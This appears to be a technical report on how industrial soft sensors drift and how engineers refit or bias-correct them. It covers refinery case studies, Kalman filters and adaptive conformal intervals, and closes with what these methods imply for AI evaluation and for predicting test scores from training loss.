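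Engineers validate the sensor offline and then online. According to Lawrence and colleagues, they usually try a linear model first and move to a more complex one only if the linear model's estimates on held-out data are poor. They then run the sensor in the plant for a while and compare its estimates with incoming laboratory results before using it for any control.

### Why soft sensors decay

A sensor that passes both checks can still become inaccurate. The common causes differ in how they affect the relation between readings and quality.

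| Change | Example | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | A thermometer gradually comes to read two degrees too high | Concept shift, because the same reading now goes with a different composition |
| New feedstock | The refinery switches to a heavier crude oil | Covariate shift if the inputs describe the feed well enough, otherwise usually concept shift |
| Catalyst ageing | The same reactor temperature converts less of the feed | Slow concept shift, plus covariate shift if operators raise the temperature to compensate |
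| Maintenance | A crew cleans a heat exchanger or recalibrates a gauge | Concept shift, often overnight |
| Changed control policy | Operators run the column at a new temperature | Covariate shift, unless the sensor relied on something the old policy kept constant |

A change in control policy can make a sensor inaccurate, which is easy to overlook. In the debutanizer data, the operators held the pressure at the top of the column nearly constant. Chen and colleagues expected pressure to strongly affect the butane content but could not detect an effect, probably because the pressure varied so little. A sensor built without pressure would work well on such data. If a new policy then let the pressure vary, the same readings from the other instruments would correspond to different amounts of butane.

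In practice, the cause of a deviation may remain unknown. Slovnaft's second sensor was in a unit that treats heavy oil with hydrogen to remove sulphur and nitrogen. It had worked well for the operators until its estimates began to deviate significantly from the laboratory's results. The feedstock and operating conditions had both changed recently, and Mojto and colleagues report that management was unsure what was wrong.

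### Random and chronological tests at the refinery

Mojto and colleagues built six alternatives to each existing sensor and tested them in two ways. In the first, they randomly assigned half of the laboratory results to training and half to testing, and averaged over 50 splits. In the second, they trained on the earlier half of the data and tested on the later half, without updating the sensors during testing. The table gives the root mean square error, with each outcome scaled to run from 0 to 1.

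| Method | Cracking, random | Cracking, chronological | Hydrogen unit, random | Hydrogen unit, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery's existing sensor | 0.121 | 0.117 | 0.105 | 0.114 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.105 | 0.120 | 0.086 | 0.184 |
| Principal component regression | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.087 | 0.103 |
| Partial least squares | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.158 |
| LASSO | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.086 | 0.145 |
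| Best subset of inputs | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.086 | 0.190 |
| Best subset, cross-validated | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.182 |

The existing three-input sensor had the largest error on random splits of the cracking data and the second largest on the chronological split as a whole. But operating conditions appear to have changed considerably near the end of the test period, around measurements 130 to 148. There the three-input sensor stayed close to the laboratory results, while the more complex sensors drifted away. An engineer who had chosen a sensor by its average error on either split would have replaced the one that was most accurate after the change. This evidence comes from a single stretch of about 20 laboratory results, though, and the researchers inferred the change from the data without identifying a cause.

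The hydrogen unit provides stronger evidence, with 689 laboratory results. Its existing sensor uses one input, a pressure-corrected temperature, while the six alternatives use up to 30. All six beat the existing sensor comfortably on random splits, but only principal component regression beat it on the chronological split. Partial least squares, which had the smallest error on random splits, had nearly twice that error when predicting forward in time.

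A random split makes the task easier because it puts results from every period in both the training and test data. When the sensor estimates measurement 300, there is about a 75% chance that measurement 299 or 301 is in its training data. The test therefore measures how well the sensor fills gaps within periods its training data already covers. The random split ensures comparability, as it did when Hung and Chen randomly split the Job Corps participants. An AI developer would make the same mistake by randomly choosing which checkpoints to use for testing a rule that predicts scores from loss, since checkpoints from the same training run would end up in both the training and test data.

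A chronological split is more realistic, but it tests a sensor only against the changes that occurred in the later half. If the cracking data had ended at measurement 129, nobody would have seen the simple sensor's advantage. In the hydrogen unit, every sensor did worse on the chronological split than on the other split, which suggests that the relation between readings and quality had changed, or that the later readings lay outside the earlier range. In the cracking unit, most sensors did slightly better on the chronological split.

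The number of inputs alone does not determine how well a sensor copes with change. Mojto and colleagues attribute the robustness of the existing sensors to their simplicity, with good reason, since each additional input adds a relation that has to persist. But principal component regression used all 11 inputs in the cracking unit and 24 in the hydrogen unit, and still had the smallest chronological error in both.

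### Ways of refitting

The simplest response to decay is bias correction, which adds a running estimate of recent residuals to each new prediction. Engineers can also refit the sensor as laboratory results come in. Lawrence and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the soft sensors in the research literature from 2015 to 2023 adapt in this way. In their breakdown by method, only 13 of 534 publications reported industrial use, although companies may not publish everything they do.

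The methods differ mainly in their assumptions about the speed of change. To compare them, suppose a plant gets a laboratory result every eight hours. After maintenance one night, the impurity level is one percentage point higher than before for the same readings, and nothing else changes.

With a moving window, engineers refit the sensor on only the most recent results, say the last 60. This assumes that the relation stays roughly constant over the window's 20 days. After the maintenance, the window includes results from both old and new conditions. The sensor has corrected only about half of the error after ten days and needs all 20 to recover fully. A shorter window would recover sooner, but the coefficients would be less reliable because they would be fitted to fewer results.

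Recursive partial least squares reduces the influence of old data gradually. The sensor can be fitted from two running totals, which engineers update with each new result:

S ← λS + xxᵀ, r ← λr + xy.

A result that is k steps old has weight λᵏ, where the forgetting factor λ is slightly below 1. With λ = 0.98, the memory is about 1/(1 − λ) = 50 results long, which suits a slow change such as catalyst ageing. After the maintenance, though, the old data still have half of the total weight 34 results later, or about 11 days. Long steady periods also cause a problem. If the plant runs at one setting for weeks, results from other settings lose their influence, and the sensor's estimates can be far off when the setting next changes.

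Just-in-time models, the most common adaptive type in the survey, keep a large archive. For each prediction, the software finds the past cases with the most similar readings, fits a small model to them, and then discards the model. Hartog and colleagues' method of matching a new experiment to similar old ones follows the same principle. The approach relies on similar readings having similar outcomes, whenever they occurred. It can therefore handle even a sudden covariate shift if the plant has operated under those conditions before, but it does badly after the maintenance because that is a concept shift. Suppose the archive holds 1,000 old cases and the software uses the 20 nearest. Ten days after the maintenance, the archive also has 30 new cases, but on average fewer than one of them will be among the 20. The error of one percentage point therefore remains almost unchanged unless engineers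 delete the old cases or favour recent ones.

A time-difference model predicts the change since the last laboratory result:

ŷ(now) = y(last) + b·(x(now) − x(last)).

Any constant error cancels, so this sensor recovers from the maintenance as soon as the first new result is available. It assumes that offsets change little between results and that the slopes b stay the same. If the maintenance had changed a slope instead, the estimate would be wrong every time the readings moved, however many results came in. An error in a laboratory result carries over in full to every estimate until the next result arrives. When the readings have not moved, the model gives the persistence forecast.

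Some plants alternate between a few operating modes, such as different product grades. Engineers can fit a separate model for each mode, though each model then has only part of the data to learn from. Switching between models takes no time, so abrupt changes are harmless as long as they lead to a mode the plant has been in before. The approach assumes that a mode is the same each time the plant returns to it. The maintenance creates a new mode, and the software will pick whichever old model seems to fit best. The error will persist unless engineers refit the models.

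### Choosing inputs by cause

One alternative to refitting a sensor after the plant changes is to try to build it from relations that are less likely to change. Chen and colleagues select inputs that influence the outcome, because a mere correlation may not last. If an instrument reading u influences the quality y, the history of y contains traces of u, and their method looks for these traces. For each moment, it takes the last few values of y, finds the most similar sequences elsewhere in the record, and averages the values that u had a certain time before each of them. If these averages correlate strongly with the true values of u, they infer that u influences y with that delay. A second version also subtracts influence that passes through other instruments, so only direct causes remain.

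The debutanizer data contain 2,194 samples from seven instruments. With delays of up to 100 steps, a sensor could have 700 inputs. Chen and colleagues kept the last 598 samples for testing and varied where they split the earlier data between fitting and choosing inputs. Over 101 splits, the average error was 0.122 with all inputs, 0.106 with inputs chosen by simple correlation, 0.099 with all detected causes and 0.103 with only direct causes. Results were steadier with only direct causes, where the worst error was 0.103, than with all detected causes, where it was 0.110. Data from a chemical reactor showed the same pattern.

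"Stability" here means that the result depends little on where one divides the earlier data. The test samples were the same each time, and Chen and colleagues describe both processes as relatively smooth and stationary. They leave changes of regime to future research, so their results do not show that causal inputs still predict well after a distribution shift.

Causes may not always be safer predictors than effects. In their analysis, the temperatures at the bottom of the debutanizer are mostly effects of the butane content. But an effect can be a very dependable signal if physics fixes the relation, as it does between boiling temperature and composition at a given pressure. The refinery's three-input sensor relies on such a temperature. A cause can also lose some of its influence, as reactor temperature does when a catalyst ages.

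### Using shift logs and maintenance records

None of the refitting methods can use what the staff already know. If a crew replaced a gauge last night, the maintenance record shows it before any laboratory result reflects the change. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes ROAM, a system that uses such records. ROAM leaves the existing sensor unchanged and adds a correction to its output, because changing a validated model can invalidate its certification.

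At the start of each operating period, a language model receives the logs, the maintenance records and some statistics on the first readings. It then judges how far each of five kinds of change has occurred: a constant offset in the instruments, a proportional error in them, a hidden change in load (such as different feed), a faster or slower response of the process, and a changed relation between the sensor's internal state and the outcome. For each kind, it gives a direction d between −1 and 1, a strength s and a confidence c between 0 and 1, as well as an overall uncertainty u. ROAM turns these into a starting estimate with

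mean = d·s, variance = v_min + (v_max − v_min)·((1 − c) + u)/2.

If the records suggest an upward offset with strength 0.6, confidence 0.8 and overall uncertainty 0.2, the estimate starts at 0.6, with a variance one fifth of the way from the minimum to the maximum. As true outcomes arrive, ROAM compares them with the old sensor's output and revises the five estimates, changing the uncertain ones most. It also uses the instrument readings. A "risk gate" then shrinks the correction when the estimates are uncertain or unlike anything in the training data.

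Zong and colleagues tested ROAM on seven types of sensor in an environment derived from a thickener in Nanjing, a 50-metre tank in which solids settle out of mining waste. They trained the sensors only on normal operation. When the change was visible in the inputs, as with an unusually high load, the mean absolute error without ROAM ranged from 0.06 to 11.2 across the seven types. When the change was hidden, as with a failure in the dosing of a settling agent, all seven had errors between 22.8 and 24.4. The choice of sensor made little difference in that case, as one would expect under concept shift.

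ROAM reduced the hidden-shift errors by about 20%, to between 18.2 and 19.7. For one of the sensors, a small neural network, fine-tuning the whole network left the error at 22.9, compared with 18.3 using ROAM. But even with ROAM, that sensor's error was hundreds of times larger than in normal operation, when it was about 0.02. In simulated penicillin production, ROAM reduced the same network's error under process faults by 11%.

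The language model contributed little to the gain on hidden shifts. When Zong and colleagues ran ROAM with a neutral starting estimate in place of the language model's judgments, the error fell from 22.96 to 18.47, compared with 18.33 when the judgments were included. About 97% of the improvement therefore came from the true outcomes and instrument readings. The judgments helped somewhat more with faulty instruments, where they lowered the error from 1.86 to 1.75. Replacing the language model with one from another company changed the errors by at most 5%.

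Removing the risk gate had a much larger effect. The error on hidden shifts fell to 5.3, less than a third of ROAM's error with the gate. On visible shifts, however, the error rose from 0.55 to 0.73, worse than the uncorrected sensor's 0.67. The gate prevents harmful corrections, but it also blocks most of the useful ones when the plant has changed in ways the training data did not cover.

ROAM also depends on frequent feedback. Each operating period in the thickener tests lasted 300 minutes, and true outcomes arrived after a delay but within the same period. A plant that samples every eight hours would get at most one laboratory result in that time, and often none. Without a result, it would have to rely on the instrument readings and the language model's judgments, and Zong and colleagues did not report how well ROAM works with those alone.

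## How does online bias correction work, and when does it do harm?

Instead of refitting a soft sensor, an engineer can leave the fitted rule f alone and add one number, b, to every prediction:

ŷ = f(x) + b.

Each time a laboratory result y arrives, the engineer computes the residual of the uncorrected rule and moves b part of the way towards it:

b ← (1 − λ)b + λ(y − f(x)).

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, b equals the latest residual. With a smaller λ, b is an average of past residuals in which older ones count less.

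### Speed against noise

Suppose b is 0 when a new feedstock raises the true value by 10 at every reading. With λ = 0.3, each result removes 30% of the remaining error, so the error falls to 7, 4.9 and 3.4 after the first three results and to 1.7 after the fifth. If results arrive every eight hours, the fifth arrives after 40 hours. With λ = 1, the first result would remove the whole error.

The price of speed is noise. If each residual contains independent measurement noise of variance σ², some of it ends up in b. The variance V of b settles where one more update leaves it unchanged:

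V = (1 − λ)²V + λ²σ², so V = λσ²/(2 − λ).

| λ | Error left from an offset of 10 after three results | After five results | Noise variance of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 0.05σ² |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.18σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.33σ² |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | σ² |

This noise makes predictions worse even when nothing in the plant has changed. At λ = 1, the gap between a prediction and the next laboratory result has twice the variance it would have without correction.

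Quelhas and Pinto (2009) derived the same doubling in *Soft sensor models*, an ADCHEM conference paper on chemical process control. They listed four questions about this one-parameter correction: what the best form of f is, how often to update b, how updating affects the errors, and how unmeasured disturbances affect them. In their view, engineers put most of their effort into the form of f, let practical matters such as the availability of laboratory technicians decide how often to update, and normally ignore the other two questions.

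Quelhas and Pinto simulated a sensor for the heavier molecules in liquefied petroleum gas. The feed's composition varied among three values and was not measured. In one version, the uncorrected sensor was exactly right whenever the feed was normal. Correction brought the average error to zero but spread the errors out, because residuals from unusual feeds carried over into normal periods.

The variance doubles only if successive residuals are uncorrelated, as they were in this simulation, where each operating condition was drawn independently at random. If successive residuals have a correlation of ρ, the variance after full correction is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance without it, so correction reduces the variance once ρ exceeds one half. Real plants usually change more gradually than the simulated one, so the increase in variance is probably smaller there.

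As a compromise, Quelhas and Pinto suggest adding only half of the latest residual. Unlike a correction weighted by λ, theirs does not build on the previous correction, so half of a lasting offset would remain indefinitely.

### Telling lasting bias from random error

In *Practical Process Control Part 22*, an article for working engineers, King gives 0.35 as the typical weight in industry and calls the usual way of updating flawed. Any random error in a laboratory result goes straight into b. King says this multiplies the error variance by 1 + K², where K is the weight, or by 1.12 at K = 0.35. That factor counts only the noise from the latest result, and including the noise left over from earlier results raises it to 2/(2 − K), or 1.21.

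The engineer can instead keep a running total of the residuals, known as a cumulative sum or CUSUM. Suppose six residuals are 3, −2, −1, 2, −3 and 1. The running total is 3, 1, 0, 2, −1 and 0, which stays near zero. If the same random errors occur on top of a lasting bias of 4, the residuals are 7, 2, 3, 6, 1 and 5, and the total climbs to 7, 9, 12, 18, 19 and 24. The slope, about 4 per result, estimates the bias. The engineer adds it to b in one step and leaves b unchanged while the total stays level.

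In King's example, the engineer estimates the slope from the last six records. King defends waiting for six results by pointing out that the old method, with K = 0.35, would have made only 92% of the correction by then. The two methods are also equally noisy. The slope of a least-squares line through six points of the running total has a variance of about 0.21σ², the same as that of b at λ = 0.35.

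The old method does start correcting sooner, removing 35% of a lasting error at the first result and 73% by the third. An engineer who waits for six results leaves the full error uncorrected for two days if samples are taken every eight hours. King thinks fewer than six results are often enough, but a running total of purely random errors also wanders, and over three or four results it can easily look like a slope.

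### Late and irregular results

The engineer has to compare each laboratory result with the prediction for the time the sample was taken, as when fitting a sensor. Suppose the impurity is rising by one point an hour, the sensor follows it perfectly, and the laboratory takes four hours. Comparing the result with the current prediction gives a residual of −4, although the sensor has made no error. King warns that laboratory records often contain the scheduled sampling time, which may differ from the actual one. In pharmaceutical plants, a switch at the sampling point commonly logs the time automatically.

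Another mistake is to use the corrected prediction in the residual. Engineers can write the update as b ← b + λ(y − ŷ), which is the same rule as before if the result arrives at once, because ŷ then contains the current b. If results arrive d updates late, the stored ŷ contains an old b. The engineer then corrects again for errors that later updates have already removed. After a lasting offset, the error e develops as

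e(k + 1) = e(k) − λ·e(k − d).

The error shrinks to zero only if λ is below 2 sin(π/(2(2d + 1))). This limit is 1 for d = 1, about 0.62 for d = 2 and about 0.45 for d = 3. With d = 1 and λ = 1, an offset of 10 produces the errors 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, and this cycle repeats forever. With d = 2 and λ = 0.8, the error swings to −15.6, then to +21.5, and the swings keep growing.

To avoid this, the engineer can store the uncorrected prediction f(x) at sampling time and compute the residual against it. Then b is just an average of past residuals, and a delay postpones the correction without making it unstable. King's advice to apply each correction retrospectively to the earlier predictions has the same effect.

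Irregular sampling can also make the correction unstable. *Soft Sensor Design for Restricted Variable Sampling Time* (Griesing-Scheiwe, Shardt and colleagues, 2020) starts from a rule that adds the newest error to the correction from N time steps ago, where N is a fixed sampling interval. In a simulated chemical reactor, this rule became unstable when the real interval varied.

The modified rule averages the earlier corrections over all possible sampling intervals and adds only a fraction of the newest error. If samples can be 8, 9 or 10 steps apart, it averages the corrections from 8, 9 and 10 steps ago and adds a third of the error. It gave good estimates in the simulation. The stability proof applies only when the delay is shorter than the shortest interval and the longest interval is less than twice the shortest.

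### A pipeline in Alberta

*Froth Pipeline Water Content Estimation and Control* (Miao, Xu and colleagues, 2015) describes a correction in daily use at Syncrude, a Canadian oil sands company. Its pipeline carries froth containing bitumen, a heavy form of oil, and operators add hot water to keep the froth moving. Too little water can plug the pipeline, and too much means the froth needs reprocessing. Laboratory results arrive about every hour and a half, after a delay of around one hour.

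The correction uses both the latest error and the running sum of errors, so a lasting offset eventually disappears. On one of the two pumping lines, the sensor had an obvious offset, possibly from faulty instruments, and correction reduced its mean absolute error from 1.72 to 0.91 percentage points of water. The other line had little offset to remove, and its error fell only from 0.95 to 0.90.

Correction hardly changed the standard deviation of the errors on either line. On the line with the offset, it went from 1.17 to 1.19, so correction removed the offset but not the scatter. The paper also reports that the root mean square error on that line fell from 3.96 to 1.42, but these values fit its other figures only if they are mean squares, whose roots would be about 1.99 and 1.19.

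### When the slope changes

Adding a constant to a proxy's predictions can correct them when the relation between the proxy and the target has shifted up or down by the same amount everywhere, but it can make predictions worse if the slope has changed.

Suppose the old relation was y = 2x and the new one is y = 3x. At x = 10, the sensor predicts 20 and the laboratory measures 30, so an engineer who uses λ = 1 sets b to 10. The plant then moves to x = 2, where the true value is 6. The corrected sensor predicts 14, which is 8 too high, whereas the uncorrected sensor would have predicted 4, which is 2 too low.

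More generally, let δ(x) be the gap between the new relation and the old one. A correction learned at x₁ changes the error at x from δ(x) to δ(x) − δ(x₁). The error grows in magnitude whenever δ(x₁) has the opposite sign to δ(x) or is more than twice as large. In the example, the correction learned at x = 10 increases the error at every positive x below 5, but reduces it from 20 to 10 at x = 20.

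The average residual can hide this harm. If the plant alternates between x = 10 and x = 2 and each correction comes from the previous setting, the errors alternate between +8 and −8. They average zero, but their average size is 8. Without correction, the errors would have been 10 and 2, with an average size of 6. A plot of residuals against x would reveal the problem.

According to Quelhas and Pinto, whether bias correction helps or harms depends on how an unmeasured influence z enters the true relation. If y = x + z, a change in z shifts y equally at every x, so one correction works until z changes again. If y = (x + z)/x, the effect of z depends on x, so a correction learned at one value of x is wrong at the others. For real equipment, the type of relation may be unknown. A linear sensor's good fit to old data doesn't show which type applies, because z may have been constant when the data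 were collected.

### Kalman filters

The basic rule gives every laboratory result the same weight, whether it comes two hours or two days after the last one. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity that drifts and that one can measure only with noise, computes a new weight each time. For bias correction, the drifting quantity is b. The filter keeps a variance P that describes the uncertainty about b, and P grows by a fixed amount q for every hour without a result. When a result with noise variance R arrives, the update is

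K = P/(P + R), b ← b + K(y − f(x) − b), P ← (1 − K)P.

This is the earlier rule with K in place of λ. Suppose P is 1 after the last result, q is 0.5 per hour and R is 4. If the next result comes after two hours, P has grown to 2 and K is 2/6, or 0.33. After 16 hours, P is 9 and K is 9/13, or 0.69. If results come at regular intervals and are equally accurate, K settles at a constant value, and the filter becomes the basic rule.

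The filter can also handle late results. The engineer restores b and P to their values at the time of sampling, applies the late result, replays any later results in order, and lets P grow again up to the present. The engineer needs the true sampling times to do this, and has to choose q and R. Too small a q makes the correction react too slowly to a sudden change, as a small λ does.

Sansana, Rendall and colleagues (2020), in *Multirate fusion of data sources with different quality*, used Kalman filters to combine three sources at a Dow distillation unit: a soft sensor, an hourly automatic analyser, and a laboratory test every 12 hours. Both of their methods can handle irregular sampling. One subtracts the average difference between analyser and laboratory from the analyser's readings, while the other only gives the analyser less weight when that difference is large.

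Both methods detected the unit's one real impurity alarm in eight months. The method without the subtraction also raised one false alarm, caused by the analyser, while the method with it raised none. This is a very small test. The slow measurement can also be wrong. Three of the four false readings in the record came from the laboratory, which the researchers had assumed to be free of bias, and both methods rejected all three.

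A Kalman filter can track a soft sensor's coefficients as well as its offset, which addresses the problem of changed slopes. In *Soft Sensor Model Maintenance*, Chen, Castillo and colleagues (2015) did this at another industrial unit with three distillation columns, but used the filtered coefficients only as an alarm. If these stayed far from the sensor's own coefficients for several results in a row, the engineers refitted the sensor, unless other statistics showed that the plant was running abnormally. In that case they waited, because refitting during a fault would fit the sensor to faulty operation.

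Across 750 laboratory results, this procedure refit the model ten times and reduced the root mean square error from 0.750 to 0.644. Refitting recursively after every result did slightly better, at 0.630, but some coefficients changed sign over time without a reasonable explanation.

Tracking slopes is also risky, because a change in slope can look the same as a shift of the whole line. In the earlier example, the laboratory found 30 at x = 10, where the old relation gave 20. The slope may have risen from 2 to 3, which would give 6 at x = 2, or the whole line may have moved up by 10, which would give 14. No method can tell which happened from results at x = 10 alone, so the engineer needs results from after the change at different values of x.

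### Correcting the width of an interval

A developer may care less about the exact forecast than about how far off it could be. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) correct the width of a prediction interval with a rule much like the one for b.

The starting point is conformal prediction, which builds intervals from past errors. If 90% of recent errors were no larger than 6, the interval around a new prediction ŷ is ŷ ± 6. This covers about 90% of new outcomes if old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A distribution shift usually breaks that condition.

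Gibbs and Candès therefore let the nominal miss rate vary. Let α be the rate that the forecaster wants, say 0.1, and α_t the rate used to build interval t. The interval then covers a share 1 − α_t of recent errors. Once the outcome is known, err_t is 1 if it fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and the update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next interval. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α_t stays level only if the miss rate is 10%.

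The guarantee follows from this bookkeeping. If α_t falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. It can therefore never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over T predictions gives

|average of err_t − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

This bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, including under concept shift. But with α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, its right side is 181/T, so after 1,000 predictions it still allows a miss rate of up to 28%. It takes 18,100 predictions to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target.

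The method did much better than this bound in practice. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the volatility of 12 stocks and reported good performance on all of them, while intervals with a fixed α failed badly on some, such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The method also kept coverage close to 90% when predicting county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, with about 3,000 counties ordered by time zone to imitate election night. In both tests, each outcome was available before the next prediction.

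The guarantee applies only to the average over the whole sequence, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) classes it as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee. A forecaster who repeatedly gave nine infinitely wide intervals followed by an empty one would achieve exactly 90% coverage without providing any useful information.

The method also leaves the forecast unchanged. If every outcome is 10 higher than predicted, a symmetric interval widens in both directions until it reaches the outcomes. A forecaster can avoid this by also correcting b, or by building the interval from signed errors so that its two ends move separately.

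### What delay does to the guarantee

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed what happens when each outcome arrives τ steps after the prediction. Their update is

α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With τ = 5, the value for prediction 6 depends on the result of prediction 1, the value for prediction 11 on the result of prediction 6, and so on. The rule splits into five separate sequences, and each is updated with only a fifth of the outcomes. If all five start at the same value, the bound on the average miss rate becomes τ times as large, rising from 181/T to 905/T in the example above.

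Splitting the outcomes causes part of this problem. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) instead uses a single running adjustment to the interval's width and updates it as each outcome arrives. If outcomes stay within a range of size B and the step size is η, the bound is B/(ηT) + τ/T, so a longer delay τ adds to the bound without multiplying it. This bound also applies only to the average, and the width can still overshoot when old misses keep widening intervals that are already wide enough.

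How much delay matters depends on how long errors persist. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the memory length L, the number of steps over which the correlation between errors falls to about 37%. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.95, L is about 20 steps, and errors ten steps apart still have a correlation of 0.60, so feedback that arrives ten steps late is useful. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.6, L is about 2 steps, and the correlation after ten steps is below 0.01, so feedback that late is nearly worthless for adjusting to current errors.

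In their simulations, the ratio τ/L strongly predicted the quality of the intervals when the errors themselves persisted. It predicted it less well when only the size of the errors persisted, or when the process switched between regimes.

Some outcomes never arrive, and others arrive late for reasons related to the outcome itself. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows delays of up to D rounds, but with a weaker guarantee, in which some constants are multiplied by D. It discards any outcome that takes longer. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which monitors systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, has a guarantee for late labels only if the lateness is unrelated to the outcomes. In AI evaluation, the two will often be related. If serious misbehaviour takes longer to investigate than harmless conversations take to clear, the outcomes that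 arrive first will make the model look too safe.

### What AI evaluation has to supply

A refinery that samples every eight hours gets about 90 laboratory results a month from the same column. An AI developer gets one final score from each full training run, and usually changes the data or the method before the next. The residuals from successive runs may come from different regimes, in which case their average may not describe any of those regimes. Adaptive conformal inference does not solve this. With 30 releases and the settings above, it guarantees only that the actual and target miss rates differ by at most 181/30, or about 600 percentage points, when the gap can never exceed 100.

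Correction is more likely to work after release, while one model stays in service and keeps producing outcomes. Suppose an automatic grader estimates the misbehaviour rate every day (the fast signal), and experts measure it each month by checking a sample of conversations (the slow outcome). Prediction-powered inference, a related method, uses such a sample to correct an estimated average. The experts have to apply the same standard throughout, and the sample has to be large enough to contain some misbehaviour.

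Even then, the developer may replace the model before correction removes most of the error. Suppose the grader's estimate is too low by 10 per 100,000 conversations, the experts need a month to report on each month's sample, and the developer replaces the model after six months. With λ = 0.3, the error is 10 in each of the first two months, then 7, 4.9, 3.4 and 2.4. The error averages 6.3 over the six months, so correction removes little more than a third of it. A larger λ would remove more, but it would also add more sampling noise to b.

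When the new model arrives, the developer has to decide whether to keep b. Keeping it assumes that the old offset still applies, which is a form of comparability. That may be reasonable after a minor update, and an offset that recurred in OpenAI's forecasts for successive releases would be some evidence for it. But if b is +8 and the grader overestimates the new model's rate by 5, keeping b increases the error from 5 to 13, and the developer won't know until the experts report on the new model.

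## Does training loss predict what a model can do?

An AI developer who gets one final score per training run has few past forecast errors to learn from, so the forecasting rule has to be good from the start. Developers commonly predict the pretraining loss first, using the model's size and the amount of training text, which together determine how much computing power (compute) training needs. They then predict the test score from the loss.

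### From compute to loss

The usual formula for the first step is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the formula to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and obtained E = 1.35, A = 205, α = 0.283, B = 16,597 and β = 0.435. With these values, a model with 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens has a predicted loss of about 2.7. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens lowers the predicted loss to about 2.4.

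Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For a given C, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two terms then stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows, and both shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

Here the exponent is about −0.17, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above E.

This step has been fairly dependable because training directly minimises the loss and the loss is averaged over many tokens. But the two best-known early laws conflicted. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, while Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, report that later researchers traced the conflict to choices such as how to count parameters and how carefully to tune the training settings.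 In their own experiments with small models, they found no law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, but found an accurate one with 256.

A good law can still have errors large enough to matter for the second step. When Qin and colleagues fitted an extended version of the formula to only their two smallest model sizes, its predictions of the larger models' loss were typically off by about 8%.

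### From loss to score

For the second step, many researchers use an exponential curve,

y = a·exp(cL) + b,

where y is the score and a, b and c are constants fitted for each task. Another common choice is an S-shaped curve that starts at the score g expected from guessing:

y = g + (1 − g)/(1 + exp(k(L − L₀))).

On a hypothetical multiple-choice test with g = 0.25, k = 10 and L₀ = 2.4, the predicted score is 29% at a loss of 2.7, 63% at 2.4 and 96% at 2.1. An error of 0.05 in the loss forecast changes the predicted score by about 2 points near a loss of 2.7 but about 9 points near 2.4. An error of 8% near 2.4, or about 0.19, would change it by almost 30 points.

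The second step, predicting a test score from the loss, can also fail because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a test may depend on a few skills that hardly affect that average. The score also depends on the question format and, in multiple-choice tests, on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong answer 0.05. After more training, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.30. The loss on the right answer has fallen, but the model now gets the question wrong.

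### How often the second step works

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks. On 18 of these (39%), the score improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell, and was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

- Inverse: the score got worse as the loss fell.
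- Nonmonotonic: the score changed direction along the way.
- Noisy: there was a trend, but with a lot of scatter around it.
- Trendless: the score had no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stayed flat and then rose steeply, as on an S-shaped curve.

The 39% comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't an estimate for tasks in general. The breakthrough tasks also count as failures in this figure, although an S-shaped curve fits them well once the rise has been observed. That is reasonable for forecasting, because a developer whose models are all on the flat part of the curve can't tell where the rise will begin.

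The choice of validation text, on which researchers measure the loss, also mattered. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader corpus. Comparing the two groups requires measuring their loss on the same text. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, RedPajama looked like the better training corpus when the loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked better when it was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

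Which of two training corpora looks better can depend on which loss is plotted, even if the models stay the same. Suppose a model trained on C4 and a model trained on RedPajama both score 50% on CoQA. The C4 model has a loss of 2.9 on web text and 2.5 on code, while the RedPajama model, which was trained on more code, has losses of 3.0 and 1.5. RedPajama looks better when scores are plotted against web loss, because its model reaches 50% at a higher loss, and C4 looks better against code loss for the same reason. The corpus that looks better on such a plot gives a higher score at a given loss, but it may not give a better model for a given amount of compute.

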